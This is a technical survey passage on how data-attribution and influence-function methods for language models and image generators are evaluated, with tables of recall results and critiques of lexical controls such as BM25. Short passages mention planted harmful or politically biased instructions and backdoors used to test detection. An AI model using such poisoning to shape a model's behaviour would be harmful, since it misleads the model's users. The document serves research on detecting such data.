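Text and image generators don't assign each example a single class label, so the same-class test needs a substitute for the label. Researchers sort the fine-tuning examples into categories, such as the type of task or the style of picture, and count how many of the top-scored examples share the test input's category. Few studies do this, and most don't check whether the wording alone reveals the category. Nobody seems to have run the weight-randomization test on a language model or an image generator.

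### Categories in place of classes

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the same-class test in *DataInf*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat, a language model, on three sets of text tasks, and Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, on two sets of captioned images. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. For each test input, they took the top-scored training examples, as many as one category contains, and measured recall, the share that belonged to the test input's category.

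| Task | Categories | Training examples per category | Random picks | Grad-Dot | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Maths problems, answer only | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Maths problems with reasoning | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image style | 3 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subject | 31 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.210 | 0.315 |

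DataInf approximates the influence function. It replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of the training gradients, adds damping λ, and then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. For one layer, this gives

(1/λ) · [⟨g, g′⟩ − (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨g, gᵢ⟩⟨gᵢ, g′⟩ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)],

where the sum runs over all n training examples. The first term is Grad-Dot. The second removes some of the overlap that g and g′ owe to directions shared with many other examples. If all the maths problems push the model towards the same answer style, for instance, Grad-Dot rewards that and DataInf partly discounts it. This may be why DataInf did so much better on maths.

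Grad-Dot's recall averaged 0.258 across test inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.388. A standard deviation that large is possible only if at least 74% of the inputs had a recall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so Grad-Dot worked well for some problems and hardly at all for most.

Kwon and colleagues call shared category a proxy for influence and say that few quantitative measures exist.

### Do influence functions work on larger models?

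Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, repeated the test on two models with 7 billion weights, Llama-2 and Mistral. (They are not the Li and colleagues who learned weights for groups of parameters.) They reused two of the DataInf datasets and added one in which the model names the emotion in a sentence. Each dataset has 1,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of test inputs whose top example had the right category, with Llama-2 first and Mistral second. Of the methods listed, LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively, and RepSim compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

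| Dataset | Random picks, if categories are equal | Grad-Dot | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (5 categories) | 20 | 27 / 44 | 27 / 44 | 33 / 36 | 89 / 92 |
| Sentence transformations (10) | 10 | 14 / 54 | 15 / 54 | 39 / 32 | 100 / 100 |
| Maths with reasoning (10) | 10 | 98 / 94 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

This agrees with the 2021 results on small networks, where representation scores did well on the class test and influence functions did badly. But it contradicts the results of Kwon and colleagues on the same tasks. On sentence transformations, they reported a recall of 0.997 for DataInf, while Li and colleagues later reported 0.244 for Llama-2. On maths with reasoning, recall for Grad-Dot was 0.258 in the earlier study and 0.851 in the later one. Part of the difference could come from how the studies treat signs. Kwon and colleagues put the most helpful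 examples first, whereas Li and colleagues describe a larger absolute value as more influence, which would also push harmful examples to the top. That hardly explains why Grad-Dot did better on maths in the later study. The models and fine-tuning runs also differ, and neither study compares several runs.

Li and colleagues also left out Grad-Cos, which did best in the original class test, so they can't tell whether gradient length caused the failures.

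They offer their own explanations, and two of them are weak. One is that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the influence function reduces to Grad-Dot. The near-identical columns for Grad-Dot and LiSSA fit this. However, when the Hessian is built from training gradients, as in DataInf, those gradients lie entirely in the directions the Hessian covers. The approximation then depends on whether the damping is large compared with the curvature, whatever the rank. LiSSA could also match Grad-Dot because it stopped too early, and Kwon and colleagues found that it often failed to converge.

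The other explanation is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.13, the same distance as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but raised the rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 91%. This shows only that the distance doesn't indicate how much behaviour changed. An influence function also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change by the test gradient.

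Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the selected examples to check whether those examples mattered. On emotion and sentence transformations, RepSim's selection produced better models than the gradient scores' selections. They didn't compare these with a random selection from the right categories, which might do as well because it would also cover every task in the test set.

### A search for shared words

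Categories of text usually differ in wording. Maths problems about pizza slices share words, for example, so a score can match them by their wording without any model. The usual control is BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. Another control is an embedding model trained separately from the model under study, such as GTE-Small, which matched the safety categories better than two attribution methods did.

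Li and colleagues include neither control, and one of their examples suggests that the omission matters. They mixed 20 harmful instructions into a set of harmless ones and tested which score would find them. With 230 harmless examples, RepSim ranked a harmful one first for 98% of test inputs on Llama-2, while Grad-Dot did so for 0.1%. In the example they print, the test prompt and RepSim's top result both begin "Give step-by-step instructions", so BM25 could have matched them on those words.

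The same doubt applies to the result from Panda and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction set plus 50 planted instructions that were biased against Joe Biden. Their method placed more than 60% of the planted examples in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and about 20% expected by chance. The two planted examples and the test question printed in the paper all name Biden, so searching for the name would probably do better than either method.

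Studies that do include a control get mixed results. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), BM25 and RepSim often beat attribution methods at tracing facts to training examples because the right examples shared words with the query. When the benchmark corrupted the labels consistently, shared words no longer identified the right examples, and attribution methods did best. *Select or Project?* (2026) controls for wording by choosing similar candidates. It paraphrases a training example, gathers the training examples that BM25 rates most similar to the paraphrase, and checks whether a gradient comparison picks out the original. The original may still share more words with its paraphrase than the others do, so this reduces the effect of shared words but doesn't rule it out. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, found gradient attribution no better at detecting planted backdoors and mislabelled examples than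 representation similarity, or than the length of the training gradient alone, which doesn't depend on the test input.

In *LoRIF*, a language model rated the examples found by RepSim, which selects by similarity, as more relevant than those found by LoGra. But one extra training step on RepSim's examples raised the probability of the target answer much less. This test favours gradient scores, which are designed to predict the effect of one step, but it does show that more relevant examples can be less influential.

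### Planted facts

The most careful control so far is in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the documents they wrote. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value, and between 1 and 50 differently worded documents describe it. The test queries use a phrase that does not appear in these documents. Each fact is a category, and the measure is recall, as in *DataInf*. With 50 facts, random picks would get a recall of 0.02.

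BM25 did well throughout because the function's name appears in both the query and the right documents. Among the gradient methods, TRAK fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods, including Grad-Cos, stayed below 0.35. RepSim was weak in every setting, although it had been almost perfect in Li and colleagues' test. Their categories were broad kinds of task, whereas here the right documents differ from the wrong ones mainly in one name and one value. Yu and colleagues conclude that final representations lack a useful signal, but they compared only the last layer at the last word. In image classifiers, the last layer also lost information about the subclass that earlier layers kept.

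Yu and colleagues then added distractors, lines that copy the wording of a query and end in the right value but name a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. They count the distractors as irrelevant, but a line that gives the right value after the query's wording may well make the model more likely to produce that value, so a high score for it isn't necessarily a mistake. Retraining without the distractors would show whether they have this effect.

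BM25's success creates the same problem as the success of raw pixels on MNIST. High recall on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a score reflects the model. Yu and colleagues call for datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

### The next token as the label

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and it makes one prediction at every position. Each position t therefore has its own residual rₜ, with the actual next token as the label. For two texts, Grad-Dot over the last layer adds up all pairs of positions:

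⟨g, g′⟩ ∝ Σₜ Σₛ ⟨rₜ, r′ₛ⟩ · ⟨hₜ, h′ₛ⟩.

The sign rule from the classifier still holds, since two positions with the same next token never have a negative residual product, but a language model has far more tokens than the classifier has classes. An untrained model with 100,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 0.00001, so the residual product is 0.99999 if the next tokens match and −0.00001 if they don't. Two texts of 100 tokens have 10,000 pairs of positions. Even if none matched, the sum would be only about −0.1 for features of length one that all point the same way, and a single match would outweigh that. On an untrained model, last-layer Grad-Dot is therefore roughly a count of shared next tokens, weighted by the similarity of the features. It resembles BM25 without the discount for common words.

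The label argument carries over when the answer contains the category, as in the emotion task. It doesn't carry over directly when the category is a topic or a source, which never appears as a label in the loss. The gradient can then reflect the category only through shared words or through the features. The argument applies even less to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which learn to predict the noise added to a picture, because their loss has no label for the style or the subject.

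The form of the answer also affects the gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* crosses five question sets with seven answer formats. The noise-corrected cosine between gradients is about 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of format and about zero for the same task with different kinds. Matching tokens can't fully explain this, because the options A–D and 1–4 count as the same kind of format but share no answer tokens, and the comparison leaves out the output layer. The gradients in the lower layers must also depend on the form of the answer.

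This carries over only partly to data selection. When LESS selected training data for a multiple-choice exam, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the pool. But they made up only 0.9% of the pool, so they were about 3% of the selection.

The residual also explains part of the failure on planted facts. Each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once the model has learned a fact, this factor is small for the word that states it, so less predictable words can dominate the document's gradient. Grad-Cos doesn't help much because it divides the whole document's gradient by its norm, which doesn't change the tokens' relative contributions.

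Yu and colleagues removed the factor by computing gradients of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which point in the same direction as the original gradients. They also averaged the scores of only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the new gradients, to 0.30 with the token selection and to 1.00 with both. On a separate fact-tracing dataset, they retrained the model without the documents that TRAK ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used the new gradients, compared with 8% when it used the original ones. Token selection made little difference there.

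### Trained and untrained models

The *quanda* software has ready-made weight-randomization benchmarks for image classifiers and for BERT as a text classifier. For GPT-2, which generates text, quanda offers only measures of fact tracing.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a test when they computed scores on untrained networks, but these were image classifiers (a logistic regression, a small fully connected network and a ResNet-9). They checked TRAK's scores against retraining and found that the scores were still informative and improved when averaged over more random networks. A TRAK score that hardly changed under weight randomization might therefore still be right, as the argument about very wide networks predicts. It is unknown whether this holds for language models. *Form Over Content* finds the format effect in the earliest language-model checkpoints it examines, but the OLMo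 models among these had already been trained on a billion tokens.

The test would also behave differently on a language model. With a classifier, the untrained network usually predicts a different class from the trained one, which pushes the correlation between their rankings towards zero. If a researcher scores the same fixed text with a trained and an untrained language model, the next tokens stay the same, so the shared-word part of a gradient score appears in both rankings. The correlation should then be positive, and comparing the rankings with BM25 would show how much of it comes from shared words.

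For a fine-tuned model, replacing every weight is also too blunt, because it destroys what the model learned in pretraining along with what it learned from the examples being scored. The model before fine-tuning is a better comparison because it has never trained on those examples. If RepSim finds the same categories with it, the matches don't depend on fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that RepSim did well throughout fine-tuning, as one would expect if pretraining had already separated the categories. Testing this would take very little compute, since RepSim only needs to be run once on the original model.
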